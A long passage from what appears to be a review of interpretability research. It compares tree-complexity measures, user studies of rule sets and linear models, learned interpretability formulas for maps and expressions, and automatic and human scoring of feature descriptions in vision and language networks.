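Here d is the depth of a leaf, and b is the total number of branches at the tests on the path to it. The weight w is the leaf's importance. It can be 1 for every leaf, or higher for leaves that classify more cases or more important classes.

The iris tree, for example, has two-way tests and four leaves, at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. With all weights set to 1, c₁ is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9. Each test on a path adds two branches, so c₂ is 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 18.

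We could redraw the tree so that the first test sorts petals into short, medium and long, and only medium petals need a second test, which measures width. Every flower would get the same class as before. Two leaves would be at depth 1 and two at depth 2, so c₁ would be 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. The first test has three branches and the second has two, so c₂ would be 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16.

| | Two-way tests | Three-way first test |
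|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 4 | 4 |
| c₁, equal weights | 9 | 6 |
| c₂, equal weights | 18 | 16 |
| c₁, weighted by share of flowers | 2.03 | 1.36 |
| c₂, weighted by share of flowers | 4.05 | 3.72 |

The redrawn tree is a third simpler by c₁ but only a ninth simpler by c₂, because a three-way test gives the reader more to look at. For trees that have only two-way tests, c₂ is always twice c₁, so the measures differ only in how they treat tests with more branches. In the survey, c₂ correlated better with people's ratings (0.90, against 0.74 for c₁). This suggests that a shallow tree with many branches isn't as easy to understand as its depth implies.

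When the weights are the shares of cases, c₁ is the average number of tests per case. For the iris tree, this average equals the CREP score. Weighting c₂ the same way raised its correlation with the ratings to 0.94.

Neither measure did better than counting the leaves, which had a correlation of 0.97 on the same 11 trees. The argument for the new measures is that they can favour a tree that puts the most common cases near the top, where people can classify them quickly. Two trees with the same number of leaves can differ greatly in this respect. But ratings of whole trees don't test this advantage well. A better test would measure how long people take to classify a realistic mix of common and rare cases.

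### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

A set of rules can grow in several ways. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which of them matter most. The study used decision sets, whose rules are independent of one another and can appear in any order. The rules described either the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that would treat them, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a model's recommendation, checked whether a suggested one was right, or worked out whether changing one fact would make a difference.

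Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's outcome, and how often the relevant conditions appeared. They also varied the number of *cognitive chunks*, which are combinations of conditions that could recur in several rules. For example, if several rules apply to an alien that is "coughing or feverish", a decision set can write out the combination each time, or define it once as "unwell" and use that name.

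The table shows the estimated increase in answer time over the whole range tested, calculated from the average number of seconds per additional item.

| Change | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 rules | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |
| From 2 to 5 terms in each outcome | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| From 1 to 5 cognitive chunks | 24 seconds | 24 seconds |
| From 2 to 5 appearances of the relevant conditions | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |

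Chunks clearly slowed people in both subjects. After correction for the many statistical tests, the effects of the number of rules and terms were significant in only one subject, and the paper's text and results table differ on which one. The effect of repeating conditions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers who want readable decision sets should worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new concepts.

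People took longer to answer when a chunk had a name than when the combination was written out in the rules, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. The difference was about 13 seconds in the medicine experiment and 8 seconds in the food experiment. The named version had shorter lines but more of them, and readers had to go back to the definitions.

George Miller's chunks helped people remember because they were already familiar, while an unfamiliar name in a decision set is one more thing to learn. Lage and colleagues also cite a study by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes helped them apply a program faster. A doctor might therefore benefit from the word "hypertension" in a rule, while someone who has to look it up would probably prefer to see the blood pressure.

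No type of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. One reason may be that Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions, which left 367 who could already handle this kind of logic. Less capable readers might have made more mistakes as the rules became more complex.

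The study showed that people need more time to apply a set of ten rules than a set of two, and they rated the larger set as harder to use. Whether this makes the larger set less comprehensible depends on the definition. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. The study did not show that the larger set is less comprehensible by that definition.

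### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

If a model is easy to apply, people should also find it easier to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* tested this with linear models that predicted New York apartment prices. Some participants saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. The model was either clear, with its weights shown, or a black box, with its weights hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the models gave the same rounded prediction in nearly every case, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

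In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the clear model with two features were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw the clear model with eight features were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. Comparing the eight-feature clear model with the others was not part of the original plan, but the second experiment gave the same result. Showing all the parts of a model that has many can apparently make its behaviour harder to predict.

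People who saw the small, clear model did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the large black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than people were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then tested whether people would correct an obvious mistake. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms an apartment had, so they priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was probably not the reason.

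In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated each price before they saw the model and could revise the estimate afterwards. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people did not follow the small clear model's advice meaningfully more than the large black box's. But people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. They may have noticed the strange number of bathrooms while making their own estimate.

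The fourth experiment supported this explanation. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared, so the participants' problem seems to have been inattention. A person can correctly calculate that three bathrooms add $1.05 million to the prediction and still not ask whether anyone would pay that much for a one-bedroom apartment.

As in Buçinca and colleagues' study with photographs of meals, how well people predicted the model's output did not show how well they would catch its errors. People can predict the output by considering only the model, but to catch an error they also have to look at the case and compare the output with what they know.

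### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks people did. The length of the path through the tree matters most for questions about one case, while the total number of leaves matters more for questions about the whole model. In experiments where Lage and colleagues varied the size of the model, the task could have a larger effect than size. Questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, whereas going from two rules to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds.

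The studies also covered a narrow range of sizes. The largest of the main trees had 11 leaves, the largest decision sets had 10 rules, and the apartment models had no more than eight features. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees, and on average their respondents rated none of the trees as difficult. People's accuracy might fall sharply with a larger model, as the threshold that Huysmans and colleagues proposed would imply. The Earth scientists struggled with Cubist's 41 rules, but size was not the only problem, because some of the rules made no sense.

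The clearest evidence that size makes models harder to understand comes from studies that kept the subject matter the same. Piltaver and colleagues used animals as the subject throughout, and Lage and colleagues used the same logical structures for food and medicine. But the mushroom rules that Fürnkranz and colleagues compared differed in content as well as length.

An explanation's content can matter more than its length. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Randall Munroe, in which a driver is told to take every left turn that doesn't lead to a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions could be much shorter than a list of turns but far harder to follow. A longer explanation can help if the extra parts contain something people need to know. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and others, which found that people needed fairly complete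 explanations of a recommendation system to form an accurate picture of how it worked.

Opinions differ from performance mainly when people judge a model without using it. In the surveys by Piltaver and colleagues and Lage and colleagues, people rated questions just after answering them, and their difficulty ratings largely matched their answer times. The main evidence for larger models comes from students who compared models, crowd workers who judged plausibility, and doctors who found short rules inadequate. None of these groups had to show that they could apply the larger model faster or more accurately. Their preferences are still useful to someone who wants a model people will accept, but they don't contradict the finding that larger models take longer to use.

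## Can users' judgements be turned into a formula?

In their 2016 survey, Bibal and Frénay wrote that there was almost no evidence on whether heuristics match users' understanding. They asked researchers to translate the results of user surveys into heuristics, so that a learning program could optimise interpretability as users see it. Later that year they tried this themselves, using maps of data instead of classifiers.

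### Which map do you understand better?

Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Learning Interpretability for Visualizations using Adapted Cox Models through a User Experiment*, used images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, too many values to plot directly. t-SNE represents each image as a point on a flat map, placing similar images close together where possible. They produced different maps by varying the number of different digits included, from two to six, and a setting that controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE takes into account for each image.

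Forty first-year university students compared the maps two at a time. They chose the one for which they best understood "how the computer had positioned the numbers", or said they had no preference. Bibal and Frénay excluded the "no preference" answers and the ten students who expressed fewer than 30 preferences. They then drew 30 preferences at random from each remaining student, which gave those students equal weight and left 900 of the original 3,294 preferences.

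### From choices to scores

Bibal and Frénay wanted to predict these choices from five measures that a computer can calculate for any map. They adapted the Cox model, which statisticians normally use to study survival times. In their version, the chance that a student prefers map i to map j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(v_i − v_j)))

Here v_i is the list of measures for map i, and β is a list of weights, one per measure. Multiplying each measure by its weight and adding up the results gives the map's score, β·v_i. Two maps with the same score each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A map that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The program looks for the weights that make the students' actual choices most probable.

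Contrary to the survey's claim, researchers can therefore turn users' choices into numerical scores, even without the five measures. If 73% of students prefer map A to map B, and 73% prefer B to C, then A scores 1 point above B and 2 above C. The model then predicts that 88% will prefer A to C, which a researcher can check. If only 60% do, a single score for each map can't describe these students' preferences.

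Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the predictions, so a map with a score of 4 isn't twice as understandable as one with a score of 2. The gap between two maps' scores also depends on how consistently people choose. If half of the students had picked at random, the 73% would have fallen to about 62% and the gap between A and B from 1 point to 0.47, even with the same maps.

### How well did the formula predict the students' choices?

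Bibal and Frénay fitted the weights to 20 of the students, tested them on the other ten, and repeated this for 1,000 random divisions of the group. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | What it measures | Agreement with students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | How many different digits are on the map | 63.6% |
| Average between-within | Distances between classes, compared with distances inside them | 65.6% |
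| Hypothesis margin | How much farther away the nearest point of another class is than the nearest of the same class | 67.0% |
| Distance consistency | How many points lie closer to the centre of another class than to their own | 68.5% |
| Neighbourhood preservation | How many of an image's neighbours in the original data are still its neighbours on the map | 71.5% |
| All five combined | The weighted sum | 76.4% |

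The combination beat neighbourhood preservation in 99.3% of the divisions, so the result didn't depend on which of the 30 students were in the test group, but a different 30 might have given a different figure. Nearly all of the combination's performance came from three measures. Neighbourhood preservation came first, average between-within added about 3.5 points, and the number of classes added another 1.5. Average between-within was the weakest of the three measures of class separation when used alone, so how well a measure does alone is a poor guide to what it adds to a combination.

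The number of classes is an awkward measure to include. The students sometimes compared a map of two digits with a map of six, so their choice may have reflected how complicated the data was, regardless of how t-SNE mapped it. A formula that scores maps on the data's complexity can't help someone find the clearest map of a single dataset.

Neighbourhood preservation was the best single measure, which is also strange because it uses the original pixel data, and nobody can compare distances between points in 784 dimensions. In interviews, students said they had looked for well-separated groups. Perhaps maps that preserve neighbourhoods also tend to look tidy in ways that the three measures of separation don't capture. The formula would then predict the students' choices without describing their reasons.

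Bibal and Frénay assumed that students who chose a map understood it, but they didn't check. Two students said that when they couldn't decide, they had preferred a map that looked like a clock, with the 1s on the left, the 2s at the top, the 3s on the right and the 4s at the bottom. This resemblance is a coincidence and doesn't help anyone understand how t-SNE works. A better test of understanding would have been to show students a new image and ask where on the map it belonged.

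### Formulas for plots and mathematical expressions

Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, had already fitted a formula to people's opinions of plots. Twenty people with graduate training rated 40 scatterplots from four datasets. A weighted sum of six automatic measures accounted for 86% of the variation in the median ratings, compared with 55% for the best single measure. However, the formula accounted for 91% of the variation on one dataset but 57% on another, and a single measure did better than the formula on two of the four datasets. These percentages also appear to come from the same 40 plots used to set the weights, so the formula might do worse on new plots.

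Some of the weights make little sense by themselves. Difficulty in separating the classes counts against a plot when the classifier is an SVM (weight 0.82) but in its favour when the classifier is a decision tree (weight −0.78). This can happen when two measures overlap heavily and the formula relies on the small difference between them.

The same 20 people also saw 25 mathematical expressions for ten seconds each, wrote them down from memory and rated how hard they were to understand. Fewer people correctly wrote down the expressions that were rated harder (a correlation of magnitude 0.94), which gives the ratings some support. Icke and Rosenberg fitted a second formula, in which longer and more deeply nested expressions are harder, and expressions that divide into several compact blocks are easier. Its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the ratings, again on the expressions used to fit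 it.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used questions with right and wrong answers. Their online survey had 334 respondents, who answered eight questions each. Some questions asked for the output of an expression, such as (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is about −41. Others asked how an expression behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it is always defined. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted this formula to the result, as a percentage:

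interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the total number of variables, constants and operations, o is the number of operations, f is the number of non-arithmetic operations (such as logarithms and sines), and c measures how many of these are applied directly to the result of another, as in log(sin(x)). Adding "+ x" to an expression lowers its score by 0.9, while taking the logarithm of the whole expression lowers it by at least 4.1.

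The survey produced 2,672 answers. Virgolin and colleagues merged expressions with the same four counts and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. On points not used to fit it, the formula explained about half of the variation. That result is much less impressive than a correlation of 0.96, but it comes from a fairer test.

The two formulas can disagree about which expression is easier. The table applies both of them to two expressions from the 2012 study.

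| | log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | ((t × x) / u) − ((y − z) / x) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 11 | 11 |
| People who wrote it down correctly | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Median difficulty rating, from 0 (very easy) to 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Difficulty according to Icke and Rosenberg's formula | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Interpretability according to Virgolin and colleagues' formula | 60% or less | 74% |

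Icke and Rosenberg's formula correctly ranks the sum of logarithms as easier, while Virgolin and colleagues' formula ranks it as harder. Each formula may be right for its own task. A row of logarithms is repetitive, so it is easy to remember for ten seconds, but most people find it hard to calculate, and it is undefined when a variable is negative. A score for "the interpretability of expressions" measures how easy they are to remember or how easy they are to work out.

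Virgolin and colleagues then used their formula as Bibal and Frénay had hoped, in a program that searches for expressions that fit data. They compared this with the usual approach of minimising the size of the expressions. Using the formula often produced longer expressions, but with fewer logarithms, sines and similar functions. At the same point on the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, these expressions were usually at least as accurate. Virgolin and colleagues considered them "arguably more interpretable", but did not test them on readers.

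### Putting people into the search

A formula learned in advance may not suit the person who will use the model. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) therefore had 61 engineering students guide the search as it ran. For about ten minutes, each student compared pairs of expressions and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A neural network learned from these clicks and steered the search towards expressions that the student would probably find interpretable.

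Afterwards, the students compared expressions from their own search with similarly accurate ones from searches that had used the 2020 formula or size alone, without knowing which were which. For fairly complex expressions, they preferred their own to those from the 2020 formula by roughly 10 to 15%. They also preferred their own to those from the size-based search by about 20% on housing data, but on credit data they preferred the size-based ones by about 7%. For simpler expressions, the method made little difference. Virgolin and colleagues call the overall preference for personalised models marginal. They suggest that experts who knew what the variables meant might care more, since the students saw only labels such as x₁₂.

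The study also gives some evidence on whether the 2020 formula suits new people. Virgolin and colleagues used each student's network to rank about 9,000 expressions and measured how far apart the rankings were, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the distance expected between random rankings. Two students' rankings were 0.13 apart on average. A student's ranking was about 0.20 from the formula's and 0.25 from a ranking by size. The students therefore agreed with one another more than with either formula. But every network had some training on the 2020 formula's scores before its student clicked on anything, so some of the agreement was there from the start.

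Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, searched for decision trees that people could use quickly, and did so without learning a formula of this kind. They first trained 500 trees per dataset, all above a minimum accuracy. People then used one tree at a time to predict its answers, and trees with a shorter average time scored better. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from these times how long people would need with similar trees, and to choose a tree for the next test that people might use very quickly. The search needed to test only ten of the 500 trees.

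The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for data about mushrooms, but on a tree with the fewest features for census data about income. If this difference is real, no fixed weighting of nodes and features would have been right for both datasets. However, each tree had only seven to nine readers, all of them machine-learning researchers, and the differences in time were not statistically significant.

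The readers might also have become faster through practice, since they saw one tree after another. To check this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became only about two seconds faster. They had hoped to use online workers, and ran a pilot with a few dozen workers per tree. The average times for two quite different trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, and times varied too much between people to tell the trees apart. A full search with that many workers would have cost about $1,000.

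### Do the formulas work for new people and new data?

Each of these formulas applies to only one kind of object. Nobody can calculate neighbourhood preservation for a decision tree, or count the logarithms in a map of handwritten digits. At most, the formulas could work for new people, or for new examples of the same kind.

Bibal and Frénay tested their weights on students who had not helped to set them, but these students came from the same group and judged the same kind of maps. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied packing problems, in which a computer assigns items of different sizes to bins. Participants compared pairs of solutions that packed the same total amount and chose the one that was easier to understand. After an exploratory study with 73 people, Pegler and colleagues registered their predictions and then tested them on a completely new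 sample of 73.

The new participants preferred solutions that resembled a simple strategy (fill the largest bin first, starting with the largest item that fits), had simple bin contents, and displayed bins and items in order of size. A typical difference on one of these measures lowered the chance of choosing the more complex solution by 6 to 9 percentage points. A fourth measure, how closely the layout resembled a diagonal line, predicted choices in the exploratory study but not in the new one.

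This is good evidence that the three preferences are real, but weaker evidence for a formula. Pegler and colleagues fitted new weights to the new sample instead of testing the old ones, and the measures explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. They argue that much of the rest could also be systematic, because 88% of participants were consistent across three linked comparisons (if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C). But someone choosing at random would be consistent 75% of the time, so the 88% figure doesn't rule out a lot of noise.

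The most demanding test is a follow-up to the digit experiment. In *DumbleDR*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2021) used 11 collections of images, including faces, flowers and buildings, and eight mapping methods instead of only t-SNE. Each of the 54 participants saw eight maps at a time and divided 15 points among them. Morariu and colleagues then fitted a model to predict which of two maps people preferred, each time testing it on a collection they had left out of the fitting.

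A weighted sum of the same form as in 2016 was right 62.3% of the time, and a more flexible model, made of many small decision trees, was right 70% of the time. The 78% given in the paper's conclusion applies only to pairs on which at least 80% of participants agreed. On average, 18.5% of the ratings went against the majority, so the best possible model, one that always picked the majority's choice, would have been right about 81.5% of the time. The flexible model got roughly 60% of the way from guessing to that limit.

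The 62.3% is well below the 76.4% of the first experiment, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because digits are among the easiest images to judge and the students' pairs could differ in the number of classes. Neighbourhood preservation was again one of the more important measures in the weighted sum. Morariu and colleagues classify it as a measure of accuracy, because it concerns how faithful a map is to the data, and reserve "interpretability" for measures of the map alone. By that classification, the best single predictor of what students said they understood in 2016 was a measure of accuracy rather than interpretability.

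Predictions were much worse for mapping methods that the model had not been trained on. Morariu and colleagues tested this with a simpler task, classifying each map as one that people had given points or one they had marked as bad. The model scored 78.4% on new image collections but only 59.8% (plus or minus 9 percentage points) on new methods, where guessing would give 50%. The model did especially badly on a method that projects the data in random directions. Participants disliked these maps on every collection and said that the data points looked randomly scattered. Random-looking maps look much alike to people, but their values on the quality measures were very different, so a model trained on other methods' bad maps had not learned to recognise these.

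## Do these measures work for neural networks and language models?

Bibal and Frénay complained in 2016 that researchers neglected black boxes when they measured interpretability. Researchers now routinely measure the interpretability of neural networks, but they do so one small part at a time, because nobody can read a large network from start to finish. They test whether a person can say what the part responds to, or whether a written description predicts its response. This is narrower than understanding the model, because someone could describe every part correctly and still not know what the network would do with a new input.

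The simplest part of a network to study is a neuron, a unit that produces a number, called its *activation*, for a given input. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in a vision network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore switched to *features*, which are directions in the network's activations and usually involve many neurons. They find features by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time.

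### Asking people to point and describe

Early studies of vision networks used a forced choice. Participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this task. When they replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another, apparently because they could work out what the neuron did not respond to and rule out an answer. In an earlier study, the first network had scored 83% and the second 80%, but the first network's score was 23 points above its baseline with uninformative images, while the second's was 26 points above.

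Colin and colleagues removed the second image. Their participants studied nine images that activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

The score for a click depends on p, the share of points in the image where the feature is no more active than at the click, and m, the same share for the image's average activity:

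score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If a feature is concentrated in one spot, so that m is 0.8, a click with p = 0.9 scores 0.75 and a click with p = 0.4 scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks average 0.5 only if m is 0.5. With m = 0.8 they average 0.35, so the baseline still varies between features. This variation probably didn't create the ranking, because the networks with the most concentrated features tended to score highest despite their lower baseline.

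The study compared six networks using about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the networks were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images for many uses. The table gives click scores out of 100. A vision-language model scored how well each description matched the feature's images (0.19 would be chance), and a language model scored how similar different people's descriptions were.

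| Network | Type | Clicks | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

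People did worst with DINOv2 on clicks and agreement, but they were most confident about it, so a study that measured only confidence would have ranked it first.

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size. This is good evidence that a more capable network can have less interpretable features, at least among features that matter for classifying photographs, the kind of task the supervised networks were trained for. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability and capability are largely unrelated, and that the gap is not a trade-off between them. The evidence for this is much weaker, because it consists of non-significant correlations across six networks, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about ±0.81 to be significant. The correlation between click scores and image classification accuracy was −0.48, with an approximate 95% interval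 from −0.93 to 0.55, which is compatible with a strong trade-off. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were negative, and one was −0.77.

### Can experts use a written description?

A language model's inputs are texts, divided into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 24 AI experts read a description of a feature and wrote three phrases that should activate it, plus a near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. The test is demanding because the experts have to know which similar phrases don't activate the feature, as well as which phrases do.

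Boggust and colleagues compared English descriptions of features with a structured notation that specifies, for example, a time followed by "p.m.". Participants did as well or better with the notation on nine of the 12 features. An English description of the "p.m." feature led one person to write about the evening without including "p.m.". But the notation was sometimes too brief. For a feature that responded to days of the week within sentences, many people wrote only a word such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly.

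The two kinds of description had performed about equally well on automatic tests, and Boggust and colleagues had chosen features for which both were accurate. So an accurate description can still mislead its reader. The study used 12 selected features and participants from a single institution, so it can't show how often this happens.

A simpler task is to use a feature's description to choose which of two similar texts activates it. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people did this for 50 features each. They averaged 43.67 correct answers with descriptions from the best method and 31.67 with descriptions from one of the others, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

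### How does a program score a description?

Large networks have far too many neurons and features for people to test them all. OpenAI introduced an automatic method in 2023 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, the method works like this:

1. A program finds five passages that strongly activate the neuron and converts the activation on each token to a whole number from 0 to 10.
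2. GPT-4 reads the passages and numbers and writes a description of what the neuron responds to.
3. GPT-4 then sees only the description and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token in other passages. This step is called *simulation*.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the description is "words for colours" and the test passage is "the red car and blue sky". The actual activations are 0, 8, 0, 0, 6 and 4, and the predictions are 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.88, even though the description doesn't account for the response to "sky". Predicting 5 instead of 10 for both colours would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

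Only about 1,000 of the neurons, or 0.33%, scored 0.8 or more. A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple description, that GPT-4 wrote a bad one, or that GPT-4 made bad predictions from a good one.

The score also measures fidelity more directly than human understanding. A language model might make excellent predictions from a description that lists hundreds of separate triggers, even though no person could keep all those triggers in mind.

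Later methods use easier tasks. In *detection*, a language model reads a description of a feature and decides whether a passage activates that feature. In *fuzzing*, the model reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

### How reliable are automatic scores?

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature would get a similar score if researchers changed a detail of the procedure. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that the scores are reproducible, and a value near 0 means that one score says almost nothing about the next. These are the results for features of the language model Apertus-8B:

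| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random sample from the same collection | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Differences between collections may be real, since a feature that responds to computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. That explanation doesn't apply to the last row. With simulation or detection, the ten features that looked most interpretable on one random sample overlapped with the top ten on another sample about as much as chance would predict.

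Average scores varied less. On a smaller language model, average detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections. But researchers often use these averages to compare types of SAE, and the choices in the table together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. A small difference between two papers' averages may therefore come from the texts or models the researchers used.

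A reproducible score could still measure the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a rule could do on these tests without using the description. Chen used fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public website. The software that prepared the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the feature and 3.6 in those that didn't. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number the software put in non-activating passages, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of passage, so guessing gives 0.5.) The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

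A rule that wasn't given this number still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The rule's results on a second network were inconclusive.

Simulation had a similar problem. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. OpenAI's files listed each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicted activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere reached 0.227.

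These results show that a fuzzing score of 0.84 is not, by itself, evidence of a good description. They don't prove that the language models relied on shortcuts. GPT-4 never saw the order of the files, and when Chen made the marks equally informative for both kinds of passage, the score of the only original fuzzing model available for retesting changed by just 0.001.

Chen's remedy is to report the best score possible without the description and repeat the test with descriptions shuffled between features. On passages of ordinary text, a commercial model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it must have been using the descriptions' content.

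Even a score that passes this check may be weak evidence of what a network has learned. Chen cites work by Heap and others, and by Korznikov and others, in which SAE features from networks with random weights, or features with random directions, scored close to ordinary features. A feature that responds to a few related words is easy to describe whether or not the network learned it in training.

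### Do automatic scores agree with people?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave people and language models the same task. Each saw five passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick out the one that didn't, the intruder. The task needs no written description, so a feature can score well even if people recognise it but can't easily put it into words. The intruder had about as many highlighted tokens as the other passages, which limits the kind of shortcut that Chen later found.

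People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Across 56 features, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Paulo and Belrose say this is higher than the agreement reported for earlier automatic measures, although people in those studies did not do exactly the same task as the models. The table uses ordinary correlations, which differ slightly from rank correlations.

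| Compared with people's accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Similarity scores from a small text-embedding model | 0.48 |

On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's results had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Claude's results had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each feature had only three to five tests. The two people were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew far more about such features than most people do.

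The language models in this comparison are now old, and their agreement with people is weak evidence of how well newer models would agree. Paulo and Belrose were reassured that people mostly did better than Claude, because this suggested that Claude was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. A newer model would probably find more intruders, but it might do so by relying on such patterns, and would then give high scores to features that no person understands.

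Some researchers check whether the particular model they use as a rater agrees with people. *ScopeSAE* (2026) had GPT-4o rate 100 features per method using a written rubric, and compared its ratings with those of human annotators.

### Is a simulated user a user?

Language models have also begun to replace people in studies of explanations for ordinary classifiers. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) built a system that explains medical predictions to machine-learning engineers, medical experts and non-technical users. They had a language model rate the explanations on a seven-item satisfaction questionnaire instead of asking people, and reported results for each of the three groups.

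Average ratings for the three explanation methods ranged from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5. SHAP, which gives each attribute a share of the credit for a prediction, was rated highest. Its explanations were also the most complex, with about eight attributes compared with three to five for the other methods. Real patients and doctors might or might not rate the more detailed explanations as highly as the language model did. The simulated medical experts were the least satisfied group, but the system wrote a different text for each group, so the experts may have received worse texts rather than judged them more strictly.

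The abstract of *ProfileXAI* reports "perceived quality" and "satisfaction" without mentioning that the users were simulated. Corrales and colleagues say so later in the paper and leave validation with people to future work.

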